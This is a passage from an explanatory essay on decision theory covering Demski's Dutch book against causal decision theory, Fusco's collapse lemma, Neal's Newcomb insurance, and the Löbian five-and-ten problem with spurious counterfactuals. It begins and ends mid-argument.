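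Schwarz also doubts that pressing is stable. An agent who is sure that it will press, and that the predictor foresaw this, has to ask what would happen if it didn't press. Ahmed's calculation assumes that it would still bet on the prediction and lose $1.50. But it might instead continue to believe that the predictor foresaw pressing. It would then realise that the predictor had made a mistake, refuse the bet, and lose nothing. That is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing would not be stable.

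The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. A woman who is about to take both boxes is confident that the opaque box is empty. If she took only that box, she might believe that it held a million, or she might still believe that it was empty. Schwarz considers the second answer defensible but not obvious. CDT needs an answer in Ahmed's case because the agent's later choice depends on what it would believe after an act it is certain not to perform.

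### Can a predictor foresee a change of mind?

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT against a related case of Ahmed's, Newcomb insurance, by arguing that ordinary methods of prediction would fail in it. The opaque box now contains $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After taking one box or both, but before opening the opaque one, the participant must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

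| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, the participant should bet that the prediction was right. But every plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less than some other plan, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses this to answer two-boxers who tell followers of EDT that they could have done better, since followers of CDT can be told the same thing here.

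Neal imagines a causal participant who tries to avoid those two plans by deciding in advance to bet that the prediction was wrong. Let p now be her probability that the predictor expected one box. Taking one box is worth $75 and taking both is worth $(200p − 25), so the two options are worth the same when p = 0.5. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards either option makes the other look better.

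To show how she would reach a decision, Neal gives her a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and her choice is whatever the display shows when the hidden timer runs out. She keeps changing her mind and pressing the button. Since she doesn't know exactly when the time will run out, her final choice is random as far as she can tell, though she never decided to randomise. This illustrates the state of indecision that Schwarz recommends.

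The timing of her last press may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. A predictor who relies on statistics about similar people couldn't foresee that timing, so her choice would be independent of the prediction. With p at 0.5, the prediction would be right only half the time, which contradicts the assumption that it is right more than 75% of the time. Neal concludes that no predictor could set up Ahmed's problem for such people without simulating their thoughts in detail.

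A participant who knows that the predictor works by simulation can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one, at least if simulated people are conscious, as Neal assumes. Her choice might therefore be the one that determines what goes into the box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and expects her counterpart to take one box and bet that the prediction was right. Doing the same is then worth $125 on average, and no other plan is worth more than $100. EDT also recommends this plan. Neal admits that CDT reaches it less directly, since a participant who begins with other expectations may first go back and forth between plans.

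By Neal's argument about statistics, human buyers in the Adversarial Offer could also protect themselves by switching between the boxes until an unknown deadline. A seller who could predict their choices no better than chance would lose an average of 50 cents per sale. But the switching must remove the seller's edge completely, because Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can profit from even a small one. Switching also wouldn't protect a deterministic program, because a seller with a copy of the program can reproduce every switch.

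Such a program could reason, as Neal's participant does, that it might be the seller's copy, but this doesn't give it a stable choice. If it expects its counterpart to buy nothing, then buying box 1 gains $2 if the program is the real buyer and changes nothing if it is the copy, for an average of $1. If it expects its counterpart to buy box 1, then choosing box 2 gains $2 in either case. In Newcomb insurance the two do best by making the same choice, but in the Adversarial Offer each does best by choosing differently from the other, which is impossible if the copy is perfect.

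## A bet bought before the choice and sold back during it

In the Adversarial Offer, a causal agent loses money to a seller who has filled two boxes according to a prediction of its choice. Abram Demski argues that a bookmaker can guarantee an agent a loss without this setup, as long as the agent gives an act some probability and its counterfactual expectation for the act differs from its evidential expectation. He again uses "CDT" in the wide sense that includes logical counterfactuals. He concludes only that sound counterfactual expectations must match evidential ones wherever the argument applies, not that agents should follow EDT.

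### A side bet on survival

Demski first gave the argument in a short 2019 note, *Dutch-Booking CDT*. His example is a version of Death in Damascus in which a causal agent is equally likely to stay or flee. The agent counterfactually expects a 50% chance of surviving in either city.

A bookmaker lets the agent combine either act with a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. Since the bet is part of the choice, the agent evaluates it counterfactually, at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and accepts. As soon as the agent has acted, and before it observes anything new, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 if it promises to pay back 3 should it survive. The choice is now over, so the agent uses its ordinary probabilities. Because Death is never wrong, the agent expects to die and accepts the offer. The two payments of 3 cancel if the agent survives, so it loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

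The agent takes the first bet even if it foresees all this, because the bookmaker will make the second offer either way. While choosing, it thinks the second deal will cost it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 on average. If it takes the first bet as well, it loses only 0.5. It would like to stop itself from accepting the second deal, but Demski assumes it can't. An EDT agent refuses the first bet, accepts the second and keeps the 0.5.

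The agent is certain throughout that it will die, yet while choosing it gives half the weight to surviving. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) blames losses in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle on the same feature of CDT, which it identifies as letting the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. In the puzzle, Beauty wakes up without knowing what day it is or how a coin landed. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability of heads should be 1/2 or 1/3, but there is a Dutch book against a causal agent with either answer.

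In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, also from 2019, Demski asked for a general theorem and the assumptions it would need. One reader suggested a game that didn't require a mind reader. A large group of causal agents each answer "Sensible" or "Exceptional", and "Sensible" earns $1. Everyone who gave the majority answer then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2. Each agent tries to guess the majority answer and avoid it, as if its own answer had no bearing on what the others say. If they all reason alike, they all give the same answer and lose $1 or $2 each. The game could plausibly make money from causal agents, but it isn't a Dutch book, because they might not reason alike. The 2019 note also drew an objection, based on a case about cosmic rays, that the trick works only in problems like Death in Damascus.

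### The certificate

Demski's 2020 version works for any act whose two expectations differ. Suppose an agent can do a or b. Act b is worth 12. Act a is worth 20 if a hidden switch is up and nothing if it is down. Someone with a talent for foreseeing the agent's acts has already set the switch. A typical 100 cases look like this:

| | Switch up | Switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does a | 2 | 8 |
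| Agent does b | 48 | 42 |

The agent's probability of doing a is 0.1. The switch is up in half of all cases and the agent can't move it, so E(U | do(a)) = 0.5 × 20 = 10. But the switch is up in only a fifth of the cases where the agent does a, so E(U | a) = 0.2 × 20 = 4. EDT and CDT both recommend b and differ only in the value they assign to a.

Just before the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent a certificate that pays 10 − U if it does a and nothing if it does b. The holder therefore receives 10 if the agent does a with the switch down, and owes 10 if it does a with the switch up. Since the agent isn't yet choosing between a and b, it values the certificate by its ordinary probabilities:

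P(a) × (10 − E(U | a)) = 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6

The bookmaker asks 0.4 for it, and the agent buys.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 0.2. The agent now has four options, since it can do either act with or without selling. If it does b, the certificate pays nothing. If it does a, the certificate is worth 10 − E(U | do(a)) = 10 − 10 = 0 by the counterfactual calculation. Leaving aside the 0.4 it has already spent, its expectations are:

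| | Keep the certificate | Sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Do a | 10 | 10.2 |
| Do b | 12 | 12.2 |

Selling looks better to the agent by 0.2 whichever act it performs, so it sells. It bought the bet for 0.4 and sold it back for 0.2, so it has lost 0.2 whatever it does and wherever the switch is.

If the evidential expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the certificate to pay U − E(U | do(a)). In either case, the certificate is worth P(a) times the gap between the two expectations. The bookmaker can charge almost that much for it and buy it back for almost nothing, so this product is the upper limit on the guaranteed loss. With a gap of 6, the limit is 0.6 when P(a) is 0.1 and 0.06 when P(a) is 0.01. When P(a) is zero, the agent won't pay anything for the certificate.

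In Newcomb's problem, the guaranteed loss can shrink while the disagreement grows. Let a causal agent trust the usual 99% predictor, and let the certificate pay a thousandth of the difference between what the agent wins by taking one box and its counterfactual expectation for doing so:

| Probability of taking one box | E(U \| one box) − E(U \| do(one box)) | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $490,000 | $245.00 |
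| 0.1 | $882,000 | $88.20 |
| 0.01 | $970,200 | $9.70 |
| 0.001 | $979,020 | $0.98 |
| 0 | undefined | $0 |

Most defenders of Dutch book arguments hold that any sure loss, however small, shows a failure of rationality. Demski suggests that an agent with limited reasoning power should worry only about losing too much, which could allow it larger disagreements about less probable acts.

An agent that looks ahead can escape the 2020 version. It knows it would sell the certificate for 0.2, so it won't pay 0.4 for it. But the bookmaker can use a device from the 2019 version. During the choice, it offers the agent 0.2 to promise a payment of 10 − U if the agent does a, whether or not the agent holds a certificate. The agent will accept, because it values this promise at zero while choosing. Beforehand, it expects the promise to cost it 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average. If it buys the certificate, the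 certificate offsets the promised payment and the agent loses only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for certain, so it buys.

### What the bookmaker needs

A sure loss to someone with inside information doesn't show that the loser is irrational. A bookmaker who knew every mathematical fact, for example, could take money from any agent that didn't know them all. Demski's bookmaker has no such advantage, because it needs only the agent's two expectations and the agent's probability for a, all of which the agent also knows. It doesn't need to foresee the choice.

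The argument requires that the bets not change the agent's act probabilities. A ticket on an act usually gives its holder a reason to perform or avoid the act, which is why Spohn and Levi thought there was no fair price for one. The certificate avoids this problem. By the counterfactual calculation, it is worth nothing during the choice whichever act the agent performs, so holding it gives a follower of CDT no new reason to do a. The offer to buy it back splits each act into two versions, but the argument still works as long as the probabilities of the two versions of a add up to 0.1.

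Demski also assumes that the agent doesn't expect buying the certificate to affect anything else. One reader objected that a causal agent should use its probability of doing a on the supposition that it has bought the certificate, which may differ from its present probability. On this view, the argument limits how far the two expectations can diverge but doesn't make them equal. Demski replied that the bookmaker can divide all the stakes by a thousand, which should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged unless two acts are exactly tied. He added that people making Dutch book arguments never consider whether betting against an event makes it more likely. The reader was not convinced, because a bet on the agent's own act, unlike a bet on rain, might change the probability of the event.

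Pettigrew (2018) discusses the more general objection that an agent's probabilities for an event don't by themselves determine what it should pay for a bet on it. The agent should pay whatever maximises its expected utility, which may be a different amount. If buying a certificate is an act like any other, a causal agent should evaluate the purchase counterfactually too. The figure of 0.6 then survives the objection only if the agent can suppose that it buys the certificate without changing its view of what it will do next, or of where the switch is. That seems reasonable for a small purchase, but a defender of CDT needn't grant it.

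### Two steps or one plan

A defender of CDT might object, as with the Adversarial Offer, that EDT also gives different advice at different times. Demski replies that it doesn't when payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually performs. Suppose the possible histories form a tree, and a later choice affects only what happens on its own branch. Each option then adds to the agent's early expected value the value it will have at the time of the choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. Multiplying every option by the same probability can't change which is best, so the early and late preferences agree. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but XOR Blackmail doesn't, because what the agent would do on receiving a letter helps determine whether one arrives.

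One can also define consistency so that CDT satisfies it. When a CDT agent counterfactually supposes that its later self takes one box, it doesn't thereby suppose that the million is there, so it doesn't want its later self to take one box. But the same agent would choose to commit itself to one box before the prediction, so Demski finds this definition less useful.

Schwarz defends CDT against a similar charge in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He argues that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who betray each other would have been better off if both had kept quiet, but this doesn't show that either chose badly. By the same reasoning, an agent deciding whether to buy Demski's certificate can't control whether it will sell, and an agent deciding whether to sell can't undo the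 purchase. If it could make both choices at once, it would neither buy nor sell, and would lose nothing. Schwarz accepts the strange consequence that CDT's advice can depend on whether two choices are made together or one after the other, even when nothing relevant happens in between.

The comparison with the prisoners explains how the loss comes about, but it is a weak excuse for it, because the prisoners want different things, whereas the buyer and the seller of the certificate are one agent whose desires stay the same. Schwarz's later paper *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a better excuse for some other cases. It shows that, under some assumptions, his preferred version of CDT carries out the best plan unless the power to choose a whole plan would itself be bad news, for instance because a predictor gives worse options to agents with that power. This excuse doesn't apply to the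 certificate, since being able to settle the purchase and the sale together gives the agent no information about the switch. But Schwarz's version of CDT can avoid the loss another way, by evaluating an act on the supposition that the agent has chosen it.

### Conditioning on the act

Some critics of Demski's argument thought the agent might have a good reason to change its mind about the certificate, because when it considers doing a, it has the extra information that it is doing a. Demski answers that considering an act isn't the same as knowing that one will perform it, and that new information wouldn't excuse the loss anyway. An agent can reasonably buy a bet and sell it at a loss after bad news, but it shouldn't buy a bet that it will sell at a loss whatever the news.

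This second answer requires the agent to sell whichever act it decides on, and an agent that takes its decision into account may not. The relevant mathematics comes from Gibbard and Harper's original paper on causal decision theory. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, calls their result unappreciated and extends it. She compares three quantities:

- the probability of a state s given an act a
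- the probability of the counterfactual "if the agent did a, s would hold"
- the probability of the same counterfactual given that the agent does a

EDT uses the first as a weight and CDT the second. The lemma proves that the third is always equal to the first. Call the counterfactual C. Whenever the agent actually does a, C is true if s is true and false if s is false. "C and a" therefore holds in exactly the same cases as "s and a", and

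P(C | a) = P(C and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

In the switch example, the counterfactual "if the agent did a, the switch would be up" has probability 0.5. The counterfactual is true in 2 of the 10 cases where the agent does a, so its probability given a is 0.2. Conditioning on doing a therefore lowers the agent's counterfactual expectation for a from 10 to 4.

The result is awkward for Andy Egan, who proposed replacing the second quantity with the third. In one of his examples, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. A lesion that makes people murderous also ruins their aim. At first she is confident that she would hit him, but she would expect to miss if she learned that she was going to shoot. Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot, so he concludes that she should use the opinions about her aim that she would have if she learned what she was going to do. He also thinks agents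 should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But by the lemma, his weights are the same as EDT's, so his theory recommends taking only one.

The proof depends on strong centring, the principle that the actual situation is closer to itself than any other possible situation is. Gibbard and Harper also assumed that, for any act and state, either the state would hold if the agent did the act or it would not. David Lewis rejected this assumption because of cases like an untossed coin, where there seems to be no fact about which way it would have landed. He instead used counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed it, the chance of heads would be 1/2". Fusco shows that the collapse also happens with these. Some philosophers reject strong centring, though, and Schwarz calls a related principle about sequences of choices debatable.

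By the lemma, a reflective causal agent can avoid Demski's Dutch book. If the agent decides on a and conditions on that decision before considering whether to sell the certificate, it expects U to be 4. The certificate is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent, which won't sell it for 0.2. If the agent decides on b, the certificate is worthless and the agent sells it. The agent loses 0.2 with probability 0.9, when it does b, and gains an average of 5.6 with probability 0.1, when it does a. Buying the certificate therefore earns it 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.38 on average.

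This agent need not follow EDT in everything. It can hold one decision fixed and compare all the acts under that decision, as the test of ratifiability requires, and it will then still take both boxes. If it instead judged each act by what it would expect on learning that it had done that act, it would be using evidential expectations, as Egan's agents do. The escape works only if the agent decides before it considers the sale. In Death in Damascus no decision is stable, so the agent is still undecided when the bookmaker offers the side bet, and the 2019 version works against it.

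Fusco suggests two other replies for a causal theorist. One is that the supposed third quantity was really the first, so Egan's argument repeats an appeal that two-boxers have already rejected. The other, which she prefers, is that agents shouldn't update counterfactuals about chances by conditioning. She compares these counterfactuals with claims about what might happen. Someone who accepts that it might rain should give rain a probability above zero, but if she has already ruled rain out, conditioning can't raise its probability above zero. Similarly, an agent that is certain that doing a would give s a chance of 0.1 should give s probability 0.1 after doing a, whatever conditioning implies.

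In a footnote, Fusco extends this rule to agents that are unsure about the chances. Under the extended rule, the agent's probability that the switch is up would stay at 0.5 after it did a, although its earlier probability for this given a was 0.2. The certificate, previously worth 6 given a, would then be worth nothing, and the agent would sell it for 0.2 whichever act it had performed. The reply preserves the difference between EDT and CDT, but it exposes the agent to a sure loss again. Fusco presents the reply as a start rather than a full defence.

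### An agent that knows what it will do

The most serious objection to Demski's argument is that the agent shouldn't have assigned a probability of 0.1 to a. It knows its own expectations and knows that it always takes the action with the highest one. In the switch example that action is b, so the agent should be certain that it will do b. The probability of a is then zero, and the bookmaker can't sell it a certificate on a at any price.

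The argument would then apply only to b, the act the agent performs, and a defender of CDT could accept it without giving up CDT. If P(b) = 1, the evidential and counterfactual expectations of b are already equal. For example, if an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that they will take both boxes, the two expectations of taking both are the same.

In Death in Damascus, a causal agent can't be certain of its choice without preferring the other city. Anyone who uses this defence, which holds that agents always know their choice, therefore has to give up the usual causal account of that problem. Demski says he doesn't know how a traditional causal theorist could maintain the position.

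A defender of CDT can also object that making an agent unsure of its act, as Demski proposes, won't give it the right counterfactuals. The agent needs these if knowing its act leaves it with no sensible opinions about the alternatives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) supports this objection by arguing that even when the evidential expectation of an act exists, it may reflect whatever would lead the agent to perform the act, which can be irrelevant to what the act would achieve. Suppose a driver leaves the motorway early only when she is feeling ill. Given that she takes the early exit, she will probably have a bad evening, but this is no evidence that taking the exit is a bad choice.

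If her counterfactual expectations had to match her evidential ones, she would have to conclude that the exit was bad for her. Demski's Dutch book shows that she can lose money if the two differ, but it doesn't show which is wrong. She could also make them agree by learning to recognise when she is ill, as in the tickle defence, because the exit would then give her no further evidence about her health.

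Demski agrees that his argument doesn't apply to acts the agent knows it won't perform. His first reply is that real agents are seldom in this position. An agent can follow a fixed procedure without knowing what it will produce, just as someone can know how to do long division without yet knowing the answer. A logical inductor, which sets probabilities for mathematical claims through a market of computable traders, usually doesn't know exactly which of its acts has the highest expectation. Some problems even make certainty impossible. If an agent receives $100 minus one dollar for each percentage point of probability it gave its act beforehand, it does best by choosing the act it least expects.

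Demski suggests more broadly that a learning agent's counterfactuals should not contain errors it could systematically correct. He imagines an agent that repeatedly plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first. The agent always gets 0, though the side it didn't pick would have won 1. A causal agent may keep choosing the side it least expects itself to choose and keep expecting an average of 1/2. If someone offers it 1/4 to sit out, it refuses and gets 0 again. Sam Eisenstat, whose theorem about such agents Demski was discussing, would call the game unfair and excuse the agent. Demski blames the agent's counterfactuals, because the agent has seen its expectation of 1/2 fail every time.

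An agent that rarely performs an act may have too little experience of it to correct its expectations. Demski conjectures that a patient agent would then have a reason to try the act more often. If act a has an expectation of 10 under one hypothesis and 4 under another, finding out which is right could be valuable, provided that trying a can't do lasting harm. Agents that are impatient or fear such harm would not have this reason, and Demski accepts that their two expectations might differ forever. He still thinks an agent should be suspicious of any difference, because the two expectations never differ in well-informed agents.

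### Where the uncertainty comes from

Alex Mennen objected that Demski needs to say why the agent is uncertain, because the most obvious explanation makes the Dutch book fail. Suppose a rule of forced exploration makes the agent do action a one time in ten, and whoever sets the switch can foresee when. The agent buys the certificate for 0.4, as before. The nine times out of ten that it chooses for itself, it does b and sells, because that is its best option. But when exploration makes it do a, it hasn't compared doing a with the certificate to doing a without it. If exploration picks one of these two at random, the agent still holds the certificate half the time. Its average profit is then 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × 5.6 + 0.05 × (−0.2) = 0.09.

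The agent buys the certificate for the cases where it has value, then sells it in the cases where it is worthless. Another reader compared this to insurance against a seizure that might make someone press a button against her will. Once she decides not to press it, she thinks she no longer needs the policy and sells it, although she could still have a seizure. A causal agent that distinguished its decision from what its body then did would keep the insurance.

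Mennen also considered an agent that can decide whether to sell when exploration makes it do a. He argued that it would keep the certificate. The figure of 10 doesn't apply here because it is what the agent would expect if it chose a deliberately, and the agent is instead deciding what to do if its attempt to do b fails.

An agent might instead be uncertain because it expects to learn something before it acts. By the time it acts, it will know its choice, and its evidential expectations for the other acts will be undefined. Mennen pointed out that the certificate must then specify which of the agent's expectations it refers to. If the certificate uses the earlier counterfactual expectation, the agent will have a newer one when it chooses and may not want to sell. If the certificate uses the later expectation, it is valuable only if the agent does a when a looks inferior. The agent knows it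 won't do this, so it never buys the certificate.

In reply, Demski distinguished between a decision theory as a norm and as an algorithm. Academic philosophers mostly treat CDT as a norm, a standard for judging any agent's choices, however the agent reaches them. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies idealised agents, more often imagine an agent that runs a decision theory. Logical induction includes both a criterion that a good reasoner must satisfy and an algorithm that satisfies it. An exploring agent doesn't run CDT, because it sometimes does what CDT forbids, but CDT still applies to it as a norm. Demski conceded that this agent wasn't certain to lose money, but objected that CDT ranks selling the bet above keeping it for every act the agent might perform, and that an agent that followed this ranking in every case would be certain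 to lose money.

The same distinction supports his second reply to the objection about known acts. Even if a follower of CDT always knew its choice, others would not, and CDT is supposed to advise them too. Causal theorists already rely on this when they criticise EDT. It is hard to see how an agent that ran CDT or EDT could be in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people smoke by some route other than their reasoning. Defenders of CDT say that a decision theory has to advise such people anyway. If so, they can't dismiss Demski's uncertain agent as one that CDT would never produce. Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, doesn't think it a fault in a theory if it gives bad advice in situations its followers would never get into.

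Demski's reply is a fair response to anyone who uses the smoking lesion against EDT, but it doesn't fully answer Mennen. CDT ranks acts as options to choose, and an exploring agent never chooses a. If "do a and sell" means choosing a deliberately, CDT's preference for it doesn't settle what to do with the certificate when the agent does a through exploration. Demski would need an agent that is uncertain about its act until the last moment and whose own evaluation then determines both the act and the sale. A reasoner that hasn't finished working out its own expectations might be like this, so his appeal to logical uncertainty supports his argument better than exploration does.

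His third reply is a weaker result for acts of probability zero. Suppose some method, such as Jessica Taylor's use of limits, gives act a an evidential expectation of 4 even though P(a) = 0. The bookmaker pays the agent 0.1 to accept a certificate that pays 7 − U if the agent does a. The agent is certain it won't do a, so it takes the money. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to cancel the certificate for a fee of 1. By the counterfactual calculation, the certificate would cost the agent 3 if it did a, so doing a and paying to cancel looks better than doing a and keeping the certificate. But the agent does b and keeps the 0.1, so the bookmaker loses money.

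Demski still considers the result moderately damning. Of the two ways of doing a, CDT prefers the one with a guaranteed loss of 0.9 on the two deals. Someone who trusts the figure of 10 will answer that the certificate would have cost 3, so paying 1 to get rid of it is sensible, while someone who trusts the figure of 4 will say that it would have earned 3. The agent will never do a, so it will never find out which of them is right.

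## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

An agent that is certain it won't perform an act can keep a mistaken estimate of what the act pays forever, because it never tests that estimate. In the *five-and-ten problem*, the mistaken estimate is also what makes the agent certain it won't perform the act. A computer program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The payoffs are known, and there is no predictor or lesion. The program can read its own source code, and it chooses by proving theorems about what each act pays. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a reasonable-looking program of this kind that takes the $5.

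Let A be the agent's act and U its payoff. The universe is a short program that returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent is another program, which searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. If its time runs out first, it takes the ten. Each program can refer to the other's code and to its own through a standard programming trick known as quining.

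Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough, even though anyone who reads the universe's code can see that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10.

### Conditionals about an act the agent does not take

The arrow in these sentences stands for *material implication*, the "if" of ordinary mathematical logic. A material conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Mathematicians use this convention because they want "if n is divisible by four, then n is even" to hold for every whole number, including 3, which is neither.

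Suppose the agent takes the five and receives $5:

| Conditional | First half | Second half | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 5 → U = 5 | true | true | true |
| A = 5 → U = 10 | true | false | false |
| A = 10 → U = 10 | false | false | true |
| A = 10 → U = 0 | false | false | true |

"If I take the ten, I get nothing" is therefore true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". The agent can't learn from either claim what it would have received. Both are *spurious counterfactuals*, claims about an act's consequences that hold only because the agent doesn't perform the act. Demski's narrower definition in *Spurious Counterfactuals* covers only claims that make an act look worse than it is and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

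A spurious counterfactual that becomes true after the choice does no harm. Such a counterfactual can affect the choice only if the agent proves it beforehand, while both acts still seem open. Löb's theorem explains how such a proof is possible.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By encoding programs and proofs as numbers, PA can express claims about what a program will output and about what PA itself can prove. Let □P mean "PA proves P". According to Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that P is true if provable, then PA can prove P. In symbols:

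□(□P → P) → □P

An article in Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, then □P → P is true for every sentence P. These conditionals look harmless, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is provable. PA trivially proves that this sentence is true if provable, so by the theorem PA proves the sentence.

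The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P. But if adding "not P" led to a contradiction, PA would prove P, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

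### The proof that the agent takes the five

Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P, unless it first finds a proof of another sentence in which x is greater than y.
3. In both cases, it takes the five.
4. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent has not taken the ten, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
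6. P is therefore true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and everything it has proved is true. PA also proves that A = 10 → U = 10, which follows directly from the universe's code. The two conditionals about the ten are consistent, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. The reasoning is circular because the agent avoids the ten after proving that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and that conditional is true only because the agent avoids the ten.

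More time to search for a proof doesn't help. An agent with very little time would miss the proof, take the ten by default and end up with more money.

Step 2 requires the agent to search long enough to find the proof. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a version for proofs of limited length covers agents whose search eventually stops. Step 3 requires the agent to take the five whenever it proves that the five pays more, even if it has also proved the sentence with the correct values, in which x is 5 and y is 10. Step 5 works because the agent treats a material conditional as an estimate of what the ten would pay. Step 7 requires that PA can prove, from the agent's code, both that the agent will find the proof and how the agent will respond.

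The agent needn't be certain about everything else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent only 95% sure it faces this problem can still reason the same way about the cases that make up the 95%.

People rarely get into this position. A woman who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her answer is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The program's equally absurd belief is about the better option, so it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent should work out the consequences of its actions, even when it knows everything else about its situation. They don't expect intelligent machines to fail at this particular choice.

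### The order of the search

One reader objected, in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, that an agent of this kind isn't looking for the best act, because its programmer has told it to look for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and to act if it finds one. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers more sentences, but they admit they cheated slightly by making it take the ten by default and the five if it finds a proof.

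A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both acts pay and follow the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten in a simple universe, because the honest proof there is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a universe that must finish a long calculation before it pays the 10. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's own algorithm follows it.) The honest proof then has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because the universe runs the calculation only if the agent takes the ten. The spurious proof can therefore be shorter. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might rightly take the five, but for the same bad reason.

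Slepnev also shows that an agent can't protect itself by checking proofs. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In his main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent follows it only if it is valid. The program searches for a proof that taking the five pays 5 and that any other action pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes the five, which makes the conclusion true. It follows by Löb's theorem that such a proof does exist, so the agent takes the five.

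Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out how the search order matters. The agent has a *provability oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof, so the agent never has to search forever. For each act, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that the act provably leads to. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff.

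Suppose the list for the five begins with 5 and the list for the ten begins with 0. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, every conditional about taking the ten would be provable. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and it would take the five. So if "the agent doesn't take the ten" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Benson-Tilsen shows that the choice depends only on the first entry in each list, the true payoffs and the rule for breaking ties. For example:

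| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | takes the five |
| 10 | 0 | takes the five |
| 0 | 5 | takes the ten |
| 10 | 10 | takes the ten |

In the third row, a spurious counterfactual works in the agent's favour. The agent proves that it won't take the five, records a payoff of 0 for taking the five, and takes the ten.

These arguments require the agent to know its own search order. It has to infer from the existence of a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 that it will find this proof before a proof of A = 10 → U = 10. If an agent could make this kind of inference whatever its search order, it could prove by similar arguments both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

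### Telling honest conditionals from spurious ones

The agent could avoid the problem by ignoring spurious conditionals, but it would need a way to recognise them. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested that a conditional is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its first half. Slepnev replied that one can adjust a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any such test depends on details irrelevant to the decision.

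Garrabrant informally conjectured that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that an act leads to some result, and either can't prove the opposite or needs a much longer proof, then the result is a real consequence of the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this fails. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 pays 5. The agent performs act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise performs act 2. PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so act 1 would presumably pay 10.

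PA nevertheless proves that if the agent performs act 1, the payoff is 0. Suppose that the agent performs act 1 and the payoff isn't 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent performs act 1 and therefore that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. A consistent system can't do this, so the supposition is false.

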